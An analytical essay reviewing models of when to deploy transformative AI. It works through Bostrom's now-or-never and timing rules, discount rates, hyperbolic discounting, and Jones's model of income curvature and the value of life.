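# Discounting, diminishing marginal utility and distributional effects in models of when to deploy transformative AI

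## Setting up the decision before any adjustment

Transformative AI is AI able to change economic growth, medicine and mortality on a historic scale. It might cure most diseases and slow or reverse ageing, so that people alive today live far longer and better. It might also escape its developers' control and kill everyone. Safety research can make extinction less likely, which is a reason to delay deployment while that research continues. But about 170,000 people die every day, and some of those who die during a delay would have lived if a working system had arrived sooner.

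A small literature in economics and philosophy estimates how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting to have transformative AI now, and how long it would be worth waiting for better odds. The answers depend heavily on choices about value, such as how much a distant year of life counts relative to a near one. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts with a calculation that makes no such adjustments and counts every year of life equally, whenever it comes and whoever lives it. Bostrom treats deployment as a single event with a date, though he grants that it would probably be more gradual in reality.

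The calculation can answer two different questions. The now-or-never question is whether to deploy today or never, and the now-or-later question is whether to deploy today or after more safety work. Each comparison gives a tolerable risk, which is the highest catastrophe probability at which deploying now beats the alternative. The catastrophe probability is the chance that deployment at a given date kills everyone. On Bostrom's figures, the tolerable risk is about 97% if the alternative is never deploying, and about 19% if the alternative is waiting while the danger shrinks by 10% a year. The 97% figure therefore does not apply to an argument about a five-year delay. Adjustments to the model also affect the two comparisons differently. For example, discounting future years always lowers the tolerable risk in the now-or-never comparison, but it can make the best deployment date earlier or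 later.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the welfare of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts the welfare of people who may come to exist, so it treats extinction as the loss of every later generation as well as the present one. Many readers objected to leaving those generations out. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that he was working out the implications of one element of a more complicated ethics.

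### Now or never

Take a person who can expect 40 more years of life without transformative AI and 1,400 with it. If deployment goes wrong, the person dies at once. With a catastrophe probability of x, deploying now gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years and never deploying gives 40, so deployment comes out ahead when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%.

Bostrom gets the figure of 40 years of remaining life by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73, and rounding the result. The true figure is probably a bit higher, because life expectancy at birth includes deaths in infancy, and someone who has already reached 30 can expect to live past 73. With 45 years instead of 40, the tolerable risk is 96.8%, so the difference hardly matters here.

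The 1,400-year figure is based on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at about 0.07% permanently, the average person would live another 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. Bostrom calls this estimate conservative because most deaths at that age have external causes that an advanced AI might also reduce. When a commenter complained that the number looked arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to make a point about life expectancy.

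The result depends mainly on the assumption that AI would end ageing, and much less on the exact life expectancy that follows. If people could expect to live 1,000 more years, the tolerable risk would still be 96%. Bostrom also considers a case in which the underlying process of ageing is unchanged and people gain only 20 years, living 60 more instead of 40. The tolerable risk is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%, compared with 97% if AI ends ageing.

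To generalise the rule, Bostrom works with yearly death rates. Background mortality, written m0, is the yearly chance of dying from causes other than the deployment of AI, and m1 is the yearly chance of dying after a successful deployment. A constant death rate of m implies 1/m years of remaining life, so 40 years corresponds to m0 = 0.025 and 1,400 years to m1 ≈ 0.0007. (A single constant rate is a crude description of a population that contains both teenagers and ninety-year-olds, and the crudeness matters most for the question of who gains.) He then lets the years differ in quality. The quality ratio, q1/q0, is how good a year after successful deployment is, divided by how good a year is now. The tolerable risk becomes

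1 − (m1/m0) × (q0/q1).

| Remaining years after success | Quality ratio 1 | Quality ratio 2 | Quality ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

A higher quality of life can justify much of the risk that a longer life would. By this calculation, a person who gains only 20 years, but expects every year after deployment to be ten times as good as a year now, should accept a 93% chance of death. The acceptable risk in the 60-year case depends heavily on this quality ratio, and few readers will have a firm opinion on whether it should be 2 or 10.

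The rule also leaves out outcomes worse than death, because it requires both quality weights to be positive and assumes that deployment either succeeds or kills everyone. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that a near miss could leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls the system. Suppose deployment had a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years of life, each as bad as a year after a success would be good. The tolerable probability of extinction would drop from 97% to 77%, because each percentage point of probability given to such a future lowers it by two points. Nobody has a good estimate of that 10%, but leaving the possibility out implicitly sets it at zero.

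The now-or-never rule shows only that, on the stated assumptions, deployment raises life expectancy up to a 97% risk of catastrophe. Bostrom notes that the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that the rule therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a policy of killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that policy monstrous. Bostrom answered that he had never meant the rule to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it would be highly misleading to say so. The rule ignores how the gains are distributed across people, and it counts the thousandth extra year as much as the first. Bostrom ends the paper by disclaiming any particular policy prescription.

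Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, does not take the disclaimer at face value. He reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing towards superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does suggest moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to slow down before full deployment. That advice cannot come from the now-or-never rule, which does not cover speed.

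### Now or later

Waiting makes sense only if something improves in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the probability of catastrophe would be p0, the starting risk, if deployment happened today, and that it falls by the same fraction, g, every year. This fraction is the rate of safety progress. The algebra is simpler with the equivalent continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g). Progress of 10% a year gives r ≈ 0.105.

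Suppose the catastrophe probability now stands at P, and someone proposes to put off deployment by a very short time. Per unit of time, the delay has three effects on a person's expected years:

- Safety work lowers the catastrophe probability by rP, and each unit of that reduction is worth a full life after deployment, 1/m1 years. The gain is rP/m1.
- The person lives through the delay itself, a gain of 1.
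- The person may die during the delay, with probability m0, and so lose the (1 − P)/m1 expected years that deployment offered. The loss is m0(1 − P)/m1.

Waiting pays while the gains exceed the loss. Multiplying through by m1 and collecting the terms in P turns that condition into

P > (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

The right-hand side is a threshold. Above it, another day of safety work is worth more than it costs, and once the catastrophe probability has fallen to the threshold, waiting stops paying. Bostrom reaches the same result by writing down the expected years for every possible deployment date t,

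E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1,

and finding the date at which E(t) is highest. The first term is the years lived before deployment. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that deployment succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

or zero if the starting risk is already below the threshold.

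With safety progress of 10% a year, the threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%. A starting catastrophe probability of 20% takes about 8 months to fall to that threshold, and one of 50% takes about 9.4 years.

The gain from waiting differs greatly between these two cases. With a starting risk of 50%, deploying at once gives an expected 700 years, and waiting 9.4 years raises that to about 910, even though the average person has a 21% chance of dying before deployment. With a starting risk of 20%, deploying at once gives 1,120 years and the ideal 8-month delay gives about 1,121. This delay adds less than a year, and a small error in any input would wipe out that gain. Precise waiting times for cases near the threshold therefore deserve very little weight.

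The table gives the threshold and the best wait for several rates of progress.

| Safety progress per year | Threshold | Wait from a 20% start | Wait from a 50% start | Wait from a 95% start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
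| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter who recoded the model for *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* caught the slip, and the formula bears the correction out.)

In the column for a 50% starting probability of catastrophe, the best wait is zero when safety progress is very slow, rises to most of a decade as progress gets faster, and then falls to under a year. Faster progress makes each year of waiting more productive, which lowers the catastrophe probability at which deployment becomes worthwhile, but it also means that safety research reaches any given probability sooner. At 1% progress a year, deployment should go ahead at once, because people would die during a delay that made AI very little safer. At 99% a year, deployment should wait until the probability falls to 0.5%, which takes less than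 a year. The longest wait from a 50% start, about 9.6 years, comes with progress of 7% or 8% a year.

The top row of the table shows how the two questions connect. With no safety progress at all, r is zero and the threshold becomes 1 − m1/m0, which is the now-or-never figure of 97.1%. That makes sense, because if waiting never improves the odds, the only real alternative to deploying now is never to deploy. A starting risk of 99% would then rule deployment out for good. With a quality ratio included, the threshold factors neatly:

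threshold = (tolerable risk against never deploying) × m0/(m0 + r).

The first factor measures how attractive life after deployment is, and the second compares the death rate with the rate at which safety improves. Since the first factor cannot exceed 1, the threshold cannot exceed m0/(m0 + r), however good life after deployment is. That limit is 19.2% when progress runs at 10% a year, and raising the quality ratio from 1 to 10 moves the threshold only from 18.6% to 19.1%. Even with unlimited lifespans, a 50% starting risk and 10% progress still call for a wait of 9.1 years, compared with 9.4 under the original figure of 1,400 years. This is because an enormous benefit is effectively the same whether deployment happens now or later, so the choice depends only on the chance of getting it. The result contradicts the commenter who called the 1,400 years arbitrary and claimed that a figure of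 a million or a billion would have produced "launch immediately" for all but extreme settings.

If success adds only 20 years, the first factor is one third, the threshold falls to about 6%, and the wait when starting from 50% grows to nearly 20 years.

Background mortality (m0) matters more than how long people would live after a successful deployment. If ordinary medicine halved m0, the threshold at 10% progress would fall from 19% to 10%, because half as many people would die during a delay. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments from another source could push the best date back considerably. He thinks death rates are unlikely to fall quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. One commenter fairly objected that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the probability of such treatments.

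Rerunning the model each year does not postpone deployment forever, provided each run uses the current catastrophe probability, because that probability falls towards a fixed threshold. Another commenter had suspected that a model recommending a three-year delay today would recommend three years again next year, and so on. If the catastrophe probability starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current value each year, it is about 36% after three years. The remaining wait is then 6.4 years, which ends on the same date as the original wait.

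The least believable assumption in the model is that safety work progresses at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up sharply once researchers have the finished system to study, then slow as they run out of easier problems. In a fuller version of the model that includes this pattern, the best pause often comes after the system exists and lasts months or a few years.

### Binder's forerunner

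Bostrom credits a model that Binder published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021 as a precursor to the timing rule. Binder weighed the one-off risk of deploying a protective superintelligence against the background risk, from threats such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, that builds up while humanity lives without one. The only aim was to maximise the chance that humanity survives both. The best time to deploy is when the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a successful deployment has fallen to the yearly background risk.

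If deployment risk declines exponentially, this gives a threshold of λ/(λ + r), where λ is the background risk of extinction per year. That is Bostrom's formula with m1 set to zero and λ in place of m0. This substitution lowers the threshold by a factor of about twenty, which already captures most of the disagreement between person-affecting and impersonal answers. With safety progress of 10% a year and a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the threshold is just under 1%. With an average person's 2.5% yearly chance of dying from any cause in place of the extinction risk, it is 19%. Because a person's yearly risk of death is so much higher than humanity's risk of extinction, someone concerned with their own survival should be willing to deploy far sooner than someone concerned only with the survival of humanity.

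### Roulette and surgery

Writers who oppose developing superintelligence have compared it to Russian roulette, as Hunt and Yampolskiy did in the title of a 2023 article. The analogy assumes a safe alternative, because a roulette player who puts the gun down is unharmed. In the timing rule, this would mean that background mortality is zero, which would make the threshold zero too. No catastrophe probability would then be low enough to justify deployment while safety was still improving.

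Bostrom rejects the comparison because nobody gets through ordinary life unharmed. He instead compares the decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous bypass operation. The disease will be fatal without surgery. The patient may die during the operation or gain many good years from it, and a more skilful surgeon may become available later. Every part of the timing rule has a counterpart in this example.

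The analogy has the right structure but overstates the urgency, because Bostrom gives his patient only several months to live. For someone with six months left and twenty years to gain, whose surgeon cuts the risk of the operation by 10% a year, the timing rule puts the threshold at 93%. For the average living person, with 40 years left, it is 19%. Humanity as Bostrom models it is closer to a patient with a slow condition and decades to choose the date, and most such patients would accept a considerable wait for a better surgeon.

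The surgery analogy also assumes that the person who runs the risk is the person who chooses it. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that the analysis leaves out what the patient wants and gives the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the trade-offs beforehand. This is a reasonable defence of doing the arithmetic, but it doesn't answer another commenter's objection that a failed operation kills one patient, while a failed deployment also kills everyone who would have refused the surgery and prevents all later generations from existing.

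## Choosing a discount rate

The calculations so far give a year of life in the 2700s the same weight as a year in the 2020s. A discount rate gives later years less weight. At a rate of ρ a year, a benefit t years away counts for e^(−ρt) of its full value. At 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% of a year now, and a year three centuries from now for about one part in 8,000. Successful deployment adds most of its years in the distant future, so even a modest rate removes most of the gain. Bostrom tries rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5%, which he labels low, medium and high, but he doesn't argue for any of them.

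### What belongs in the rate

Economists usually fold several different reasons for discounting into one number. HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis* gives the standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

discount rate = ρ + η × g.

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η is the curvature for income, which measures how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. Their product, η × g, accounts for an extra pound being worth less to people who will be richer. The remaining term, ρ, discounts well-being itself. Part of it is pure time preference, which means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later. The rest allows for the chance that people will not be there to enjoy the benefit. *Social time preference rate for use in long term discounting* (2018), by the economics consultancy Oxera, treats that chance under its own heading, "changing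 life chances".

For many years the British government used a discount rate of 3.5% to appraise public projects. Growing wealth accounted for 2 percentage points of that, risk for 1 and pure time preference for 0.5. Only the pure time preference component belongs in a model like Bostrom's.

The growth term drops out because the model counts quality-adjusted years of life rather than pounds, and a year of life is not worth less in a richer society. If wealth makes later years better, the quality ratio already includes that improvement. A modeller who doubled the quality of life after deployment and then discounted those years because people would be rich would be treating the same wealth as a reason to value them both more and less.

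The risk term can be left out because the model already contains the risk of death. Bostrom notes that people may want good things early because they might not live to enjoy them later, but the mortality rates m0 and m1 cover that. Suppose someone with no impatience also includes her 2.5% yearly chance of dying in ρ. Her tolerable risk in the now-or-never comparison falls by half, from 97% to 49%, although her preferences and prospects haven't changed. The calculation counts her mortality twice before deployment. After deployment, it still discounts her future by 2.5% a year for a danger that the new medicine has mostly removed, which reduces 1,400 years of life to the equivalent of 39.

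It is easy to make this mistake when copying a rate from the economic literature, because the same symbol can mean different things. Bostrom's ρ is only pure time preference, which is just one part of HM Treasury's ρ. The chance that a nuclear war or a pandemic kills people during the wait needs similar care. It belongs in background mortality, where deployment can change it.

In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, Tarsney objects more generally that discount rates are at best a poor proxy for what they are supposed to represent. The objection is stronger for transformative AI than for climate policy, because growth and mortality would both change abruptly on the day of a successful deployment, and no constant yearly rate can represent them both before and after that date.

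### The now-or-never rule with discounting

With mortality at m and pure time preference at ρ, the value of a person's remaining life is 1/(m + ρ) discounted years instead of 1/m. The tolerable risk when the alternative is never deploying becomes

1 − (m1 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ) × (q0/q1).

When quality is the same before and after, this simplifies to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ). The table applies the formula to the same 40 and 1,400 years as before. Bostrom does not give these percentages, but they agree with the rows of his tables in which safety does not improve. For example, at a 3% discount rate and equal quality, the best choice in those rows is to deploy immediately if the risk is 20% and not to deploy if it is 50%.

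| Pure time preference | Remaining life without AI, discounted | Remaining life after success, discounted | Tolerable risk, quality ratio 1 | Quality ratio 2 | Quality ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 years | 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 0.5% | 33.3 | 175 | 81.0% | 90.5% | 98.1% |
| 1.5% | 25 | 63.6 | 60.7% | 80.4% | 96.1% |
| 3% | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44.2% | 72.1% | 94.4% |
| 5% | 13.3 | 19.7 | 32.4% | 66.2% | 93.2% |

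A 3% rate cuts the advantage of the long life over the ordinary one from 35 times to less than twice. About 95% of the discounted value of a 1,400-year life then comes from its first century. If medicine abolished death, the tolerable risk at 3% would rise only from 44% to 45%, so the exact lifespan matters even less than it did without discounting. The rate itself matters a great deal. Someone who mistook the British government's full 3.5% for pure time preference would get a tolerable risk of about 40%, while someone who used only the 0.5% that reflects pure time preference would get 81%.

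Discounting reduces the value of a better quality of life less than it reduces the value of extra years, because the improvement starts on the day of deployment, whereas the extra years arrive only after the person would otherwise have died. As the discount rate rises without limit, the tolerable risk of death approaches 1 − q0/q1, which is 50% for a life twice as good and 90% for one ten times as good. At this limit, the person cares only about the quality of the present moment. If quality stays the same, the limit is zero, because such a person gains nothing from a longer life.

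### The timing rule with discounting

Adding the same rate to the now-or-later comparison changes the threshold, at equal quality, to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r).

The waits below start from a catastrophe probability of 50%.

| Pure time preference | Threshold, 10% progress | Wait, 10% progress | Threshold, 1% progress | Wait, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 69.3% | none |
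| 1.5% | 16.7% | 10.4 years | 48.5% | 3.0 years |
| 3% | 15.1% | 11.3 years | 37.3% | 29.1 years |
| 5% | 13.5% | 12.5 years | 28.6% | 55.7 years |

At 10% progress, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait by only two years, although the same rate more than halves the tolerable risk in the now-or-never comparison. There, never deploying offers a future of about 40 years and deploying now offers one of many centuries, so discounting reduces the value of deploying far more. Deploying now and deploying in ten years both offer many centuries, so discounting reduces their value by similar amounts and barely affects the choice between them.

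The formulas show the same thing, because ρ matters less when it is added to a larger denominator. In the now-or-never rule, the denominator is only 0.025 without discounting, so a 3% discount rate more than doubles it. In the timing rule at 10% progress, it is already 0.130, and the same rate adds less than a quarter. If safety improves by only 1% a year, the denominator is 0.035, and a 3% rate lengthens the wait from nothing to 29 years. At 50% progress a year, that rate lowers the threshold only from 3.4% to 3.2%, and the wait from a 50% start stays at 3.9 years.

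Choosing the wrong rate also does little harm in the 10% case. Someone who discounts at 3% but deploys after 9.4 years, the best date for a person with no impatience, loses about a tenth of a discounted year out of 23. Anyone's estimate of the rate of safety progress is rough, so someone who had to set a date under those assumptions would gain little from arguing over pure time preference.

The two comparisons can give opposite results. At a 3% discount rate with a 50% starting risk, immediate deployment is worth 16.3 discounted years and never deploying is worth 18.2, so deployment fails the now-or-never test. Deploying after 11.3 years is worth 23.2. A person can therefore prefer a permanent ban to deployment today and still be better off if deployment happens within fifteen years.

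### When discounting brings the date forward

All these waits are calculated on the assumption that a year after deployment is no better than a year now. If it is better, discounting can shorten the wait instead of lengthening it. Bostrom reports that this happens when the quality gap is "sufficiently large". He doesn't say how large, but the threshold can be calculated from his formulas.

Discounting adds a fourth effect to the three that a delay has in the basic timing rule. A delay does not reduce the centuries of life after deployment for a person who survives it, but discounting makes each of those years count for less because it comes later. The table gives the size of the four effects when the catastrophe probability is 18.6%, at which someone who does not discount the future is indifferent between deploying and waiting. Each entry is the change in expected value per year of delay,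 measured in discounted years at today's quality, with safety improving by 10% a year.

| Effect of delay | No discounting, quality ratio 1 | 3%, quality ratio 1 | 3%, quality ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer deployment | +27.5 | +0.64 | +1.28 |
| Life lived during the delay | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Deaths before deployment | −28.5 | −0.66 | −1.32 |
| Postponing life after deployment | 0 | −0.79 | −1.59 |
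| Total | 0 | +0.18 | −0.64 |

In the undiscounted column, the year a person lives during the delay is small compared with gains and losses of almost 30 years. In the middle column, discounting shrinks the other entries so much that this year becomes the largest, which makes waiting the better choice. In the last column, a year of delay means living a year at today's quality instead of one twice as good, and an impatient person won't wait for a benefit that safety work will deliver mostly in later decades.

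The exact condition comes from Bostrom's Appendix C. He defines A = q0/(m0 + ρ), B = m0 + ρ and C = q1/(m1 + ρ), which are the discounted value of life without AI, the rate at which waiting erodes value, and the discounted value of life after success. His threshold is B(C − A)/(C(B + r)). Substituting the definitions turns this into

[m0 + ρ − (q0/q1)(m1 + ρ)]/(m0 + ρ + r).

Now let T be the threshold without discounting, which is what remains when ρ is zero. The expression rearranges to

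threshold = [(m0 + r) × T + ρ × (1 − q0/q1)]/(m0 + r + ρ).

This is a weighted average of T and 1 − q0/q1, the risk that an infinitely impatient person would accept. The higher the discount rate, the more weight falls on the impatient person's figure. Discounting therefore raises the threshold, and brings deployment forward, whenever T is below 1 − q0/q1. Writing T out and solving for the quality ratio gives

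q1/q0 > 1 + (m0 − m1)/r.

When safety improves by 10% a year, the critical ratio is 1.23, so impatience favours an earlier date once life after deployment is about a quarter better than life now. The case Bostrom presents as a reversal is therefore the normal one for anyone who expects transformative AI to make life much better. The critical ratio is 1.04 when safety improves by 50% a year, 3.4 when it improves by 1%, and about 25 when it improves by 0.1%.

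Bostrom's tables for a quality ratio of 2 support this. As predicted, the waits shorten at 10% progress, where 2 is above the critical ratio, and lengthen at 1%, where it is below. The first row comes from the formula because his tables for this ratio start at 1.5%.

| Pure time preference | Wait from a 50% start, 10% progress | Wait from an 80% start, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.2 years | 12.9 years |
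| 1.5% | 7.7 years | 21.9 years |
| 3% | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| 5% | 5.7 years | 31.4 years |

No such reversal can happen in the now-or-never comparison, because r is zero there and the critical ratio grows without limit as r shrinks. The undiscounted tolerable risk, 1 − (m1/m0)(q0/q1), is always above 1 − q0/q1 because m1 is smaller than m0. Discounting averages the two, so it can only lower the tolerable risk. With a quality ratio of 10, a 3% discount rate lowers the risk a person should accept to ever have the technology from 99.7% to 94.4%. With the same quality ratio, safety progress of 10% and an initial risk of 50%, it also shortens the best wait from 9.1 years to 4.1. Describing discounting simply as a reason for caution about AI therefore overlooks that it can also favor deploying sooner.

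Discounting also raises the upper limit on the threshold. However good life after deployment may be, the threshold cannot exceed (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r). At 10% progress, this limit is 19% without discounting and 34% with a 3% discount rate.

### Discounting other people's years

The long-running debate over whether ρ should be above zero mostly concerns a planner who weighs the welfare of different generations. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) defines the rate of pure time preference this way, as the relative weight on people alive now and people alive in the future. At the time, the British government used 0.5%, the median answer from a survey of experts. Drupp (2015) asked 197 academics who had published on the subject for each component of the Ramsey rule separately, which keeps disagreements about ethics apart from disagreements about growth. Taking the median is a sensible way for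 a finance ministry to choose a value, but it isn't a reason to believe that the value is correct.

Frank Ramsey, after whom the rule is named, rejected pure time preference in 1928 as morally indefensible and blamed it on weak imagination, though he included it in some of his calculations. The usual argument for his view is impartiality. Pain in 2126 will hurt as much as pain in 2026, and its date is no better a reason to ignore it than its location. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people who defend a social discount rate are usually thinking of things that tend to go with time, such as uncertainty or greater wealth, and should count those directly. This matches the advice against double counting, since a model with separate terms for mortality and quality leaves little for ρ to represent.

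Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, surveys the arguments on both sides, focusing mainly on climate change. A common defence of a positive rate is that interest rates suggest people are impatient, and a government that ignored this would be substituting its own morality for its citizens' preferences. Economists including William Nordhaus made a version of this argument against Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics, which used a near-zero rate on grounds of impartiality. But interest rates also reflect expected growth and risk. And people who borrow and lend are mostly arranging their own affairs, so interest rates are doubtful evidence of how much they think strangers' welfare should count.

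A better defence is that impartiality demands too much. In a simple growth model where investment earns a constant return, a generation that gives all later generations equal weight should save a fraction 1/η of its income, where η is the curvature for income. If η is 1.5, that is two thirds. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that morality could not require so much, and that people may give some priority to themselves and their own generation. This is a serious argument, but it supports a preference for oneself more clearly than a constant yearly rate. Even if people in 2026 may favour themselves over strangers in 2126, it does not follow that they should favour strangers in 2126 over strangers in 2226.

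Little of this applies to Bostrom's calculation, because his planner counts only people alive today and so never compares generations. But Arrow's worry about extreme sacrifices for the future returns within a single life. A person who counts all her years equally should accept a 97% chance of dying now for the sake of the centuries she could gain. Many people will find that absurd and want a lower figure. A discount rate would lower it, but a person might reject the gamble because the thousandth extra year adds less than the first, whenever it comes, and not because she is impatient. Discounting would then misrepresent her reason and have the wrong effect on the timing, since her attitude to risk need not make her want an earlier date.

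### Discounting one's own years

A person who cares less about her own later life harms nobody else, so impartiality between people gives her no reason to stop. Some philosophers hold that prudence requires equal concern for all parts of one's life. Others think that preferring sooner to later is no more irrational than preferring tea to coffee.

Parfit defended personal discounting on the grounds that concern for one's own future rests partly on psychological connections such as memories, intentions and traits of character. He thought a person can rationally care less about her distant future because these connections weaken, not because of the passage of time itself. This argument is more relevant to very long lives than to ordinary ones, since someone in the eighth century after deployment might share very little with the person who took the gamble. If connectedness halves every hundred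 years and concern falls in proportion, the implied discount rate is about 0.7% a year, and the tolerable risk in the now-or-never comparison is 76% at equal quality. If connectedness halves every 25 years, the rate is 2.8% and the tolerable risk is 46%.

These rates at least have a reason behind them, but it does not extend to a planner. Parfit concluded that if a distant future self is in some ways like another person, neglecting that self starts to look like neglecting another person, which is a moral failing. A planner who accepts his account has as much reason to protect people in their eighth century of life as in their first.

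A planner might still use people's own rates out of respect for their choices. Suppose everyone discounts at 3% and the only alternative to deploying is never deploying. A planner who refused to discount would be willing to impose a 97% risk on people who would each accept at most 44%, which seems hard to justify. But when the choice is about timing, the planner who doesn't discount accepts less risk than the people do. With a quality ratio of 2 and safety progress of 10%, they would want to deploy once the risk fell to 25%, while the planner would wait until it fell to 19%. Using people's own rates would then mean a more dangerous deployment, which will trouble anyone who agrees with Ramsey that impatience is a mistake.

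Those personal rates are hard to measure over long periods. People reveal impatience when they save, borrow or look after their health, but these choices span decades at most. Nobody has had to choose between a year of life in 2400 and one in 2700. These choices also don't show how much people care about others. One commenter on Bostrom's paper cited research on time discounting and personal finance as evidence against a strong public concern for humanity's distant future. But a man who saves too little for retirement neglects his own older self, and he may still care a good deal about his grandchildren and about people who will live long after them.

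A 3% rate of pure time preference for everyone's years of life therefore has little support. An impartial planner has reason to use zero, and a person's own rate might be anywhere from zero to several per cent. A careful modeller would run the now-or-never calculation at zero and at a few low rates, such as 0.5% and 1.5%, and report the full range of results, which at equal quality runs from 97% down to 61%.

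### Rates that fall with distance

Everything above uses exponential discounting, in which each further year of delay reduces a benefit by the same fraction. In experiments, people often discount hyperbolically instead, with a high discount rate over short delays and a lower one over long delays. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Explaining her hesitation with exponential discounting would require a rate of around 50% a minute, and at that rate she would give almost no weight to the following day.

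Hyperbolic discount rates fall with delay, so the low later rates matter most over centuries. A common hyperbolic formula weights a benefit t years away by 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.03, the discount rate starts at 3% a year, but a year of life three centuries away still counts for 10% of a year now. Exponential discounting at 3% would give it almost no weight. In the now-or-never comparison at equal quality, the tolerable risk is about 79% under this formula, compared with 44% under a constant 3% rate. Someone's short-term impatience, even if accurately reported, is therefore a poor guide to how they should value a very long life.

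Hyperbolic discounting also makes people change their minds as a date approaches, and Bostrom worries that this could postpone deployment forever, as people repeatedly reach the planned day and choose a later one. He describes the mechanism in a footnote and leaves it out of his models, but a small example shows how it would work. Suppose people discount at 3% and also give everything beyond the coming year half its usual weight. Life after deployment is longer than life now but no better. Safety work has stalled, leaving the probability of catastrophe at 35%. Deploying now is worth 10.9 discounted years to them, compared with 9.6 for never deploying and 11.0 for deploying next year. They therefore postpone deployment, intending to go ahead in a year. When the year is up, the three values are the same, so they postpone it again.

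Without the extra bias towards the coming year, the same people would deploy immediately, since 35% is below their tolerable risk of 44%. The trap also requires safety progress to stop or nearly stop. If the danger keeps falling by 10% a year and people decide once a year, the bias only lowers the risk at which they deploy from about 16% to 13%, which delays deployment by about a year and a half. Endless postponement is a threat mainly when the remaining danger is substantial and waiting longer does little to reduce it. Another year's delay is also easiest to defend publicly as prudent under those conditions.

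Bostrom points out that something similar can happen among people whose preferences never change. If the people who influence deployment are never very old or very sick, waiting a few decades may always be best for them. By the time those decades have passed, a new group has replaced them, and it can also wait a few decades. He expects competition between developers to prevent this repeated delay in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over the deployment date.

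## Choosing how fast extra income loses value

Bostrom's model requires a quality ratio, but he gives no method for choosing it. Economists can estimate part of it from income. If transformative AI made everyone fifty times richer, the improvement in their lives would depend on how fast extra income loses value, the curvature that appeared as η in the Ramsey rule. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, writes this parameter as γ and made it central to *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). The figures below come from his earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

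### What a year of life is worth

Jones gives each person a yearly utility that depends on consumption, c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

Apart from the constant ū, this is CRRA utility, in which people's aversion to gambling a given percentage of their consumption stays the same as they get richer. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative, so ū is needed to make being alive better than being dead, which Jones assigns a utility of zero.

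To find ū, Jones uses evidence on what Americans will pay to reduce small risks of death. It implies a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. The matching quantity in the model is

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c),

where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Dividing by u′(c) turns utility into money, and dividing by c turns money into years of consumption. With today's consumption set to 1, a value of 6 requires ū to be 6 at curvature 1, 7 at curvature 2 and 6.5 at curvature 3. A year of life today then has a utility of 6 in all three cases.

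### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simpler model, a planner decides how many years, T, to run an AI that raises consumption by g a year and has a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. After T years the AI goes off and consumption stays at the level it has reached. To keep the algebra short, Jones treats all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once. Expected welfare is then proportional to

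e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)).

Another year of running the AI costs a fraction δ of everything people have, which is δ × u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, which is worth g × c × u′(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal, and rearranging gives the rule

v(c) = g/δ.

The AI should run until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk. Population size and the discount rate multiply both sides equally, so they cancel.

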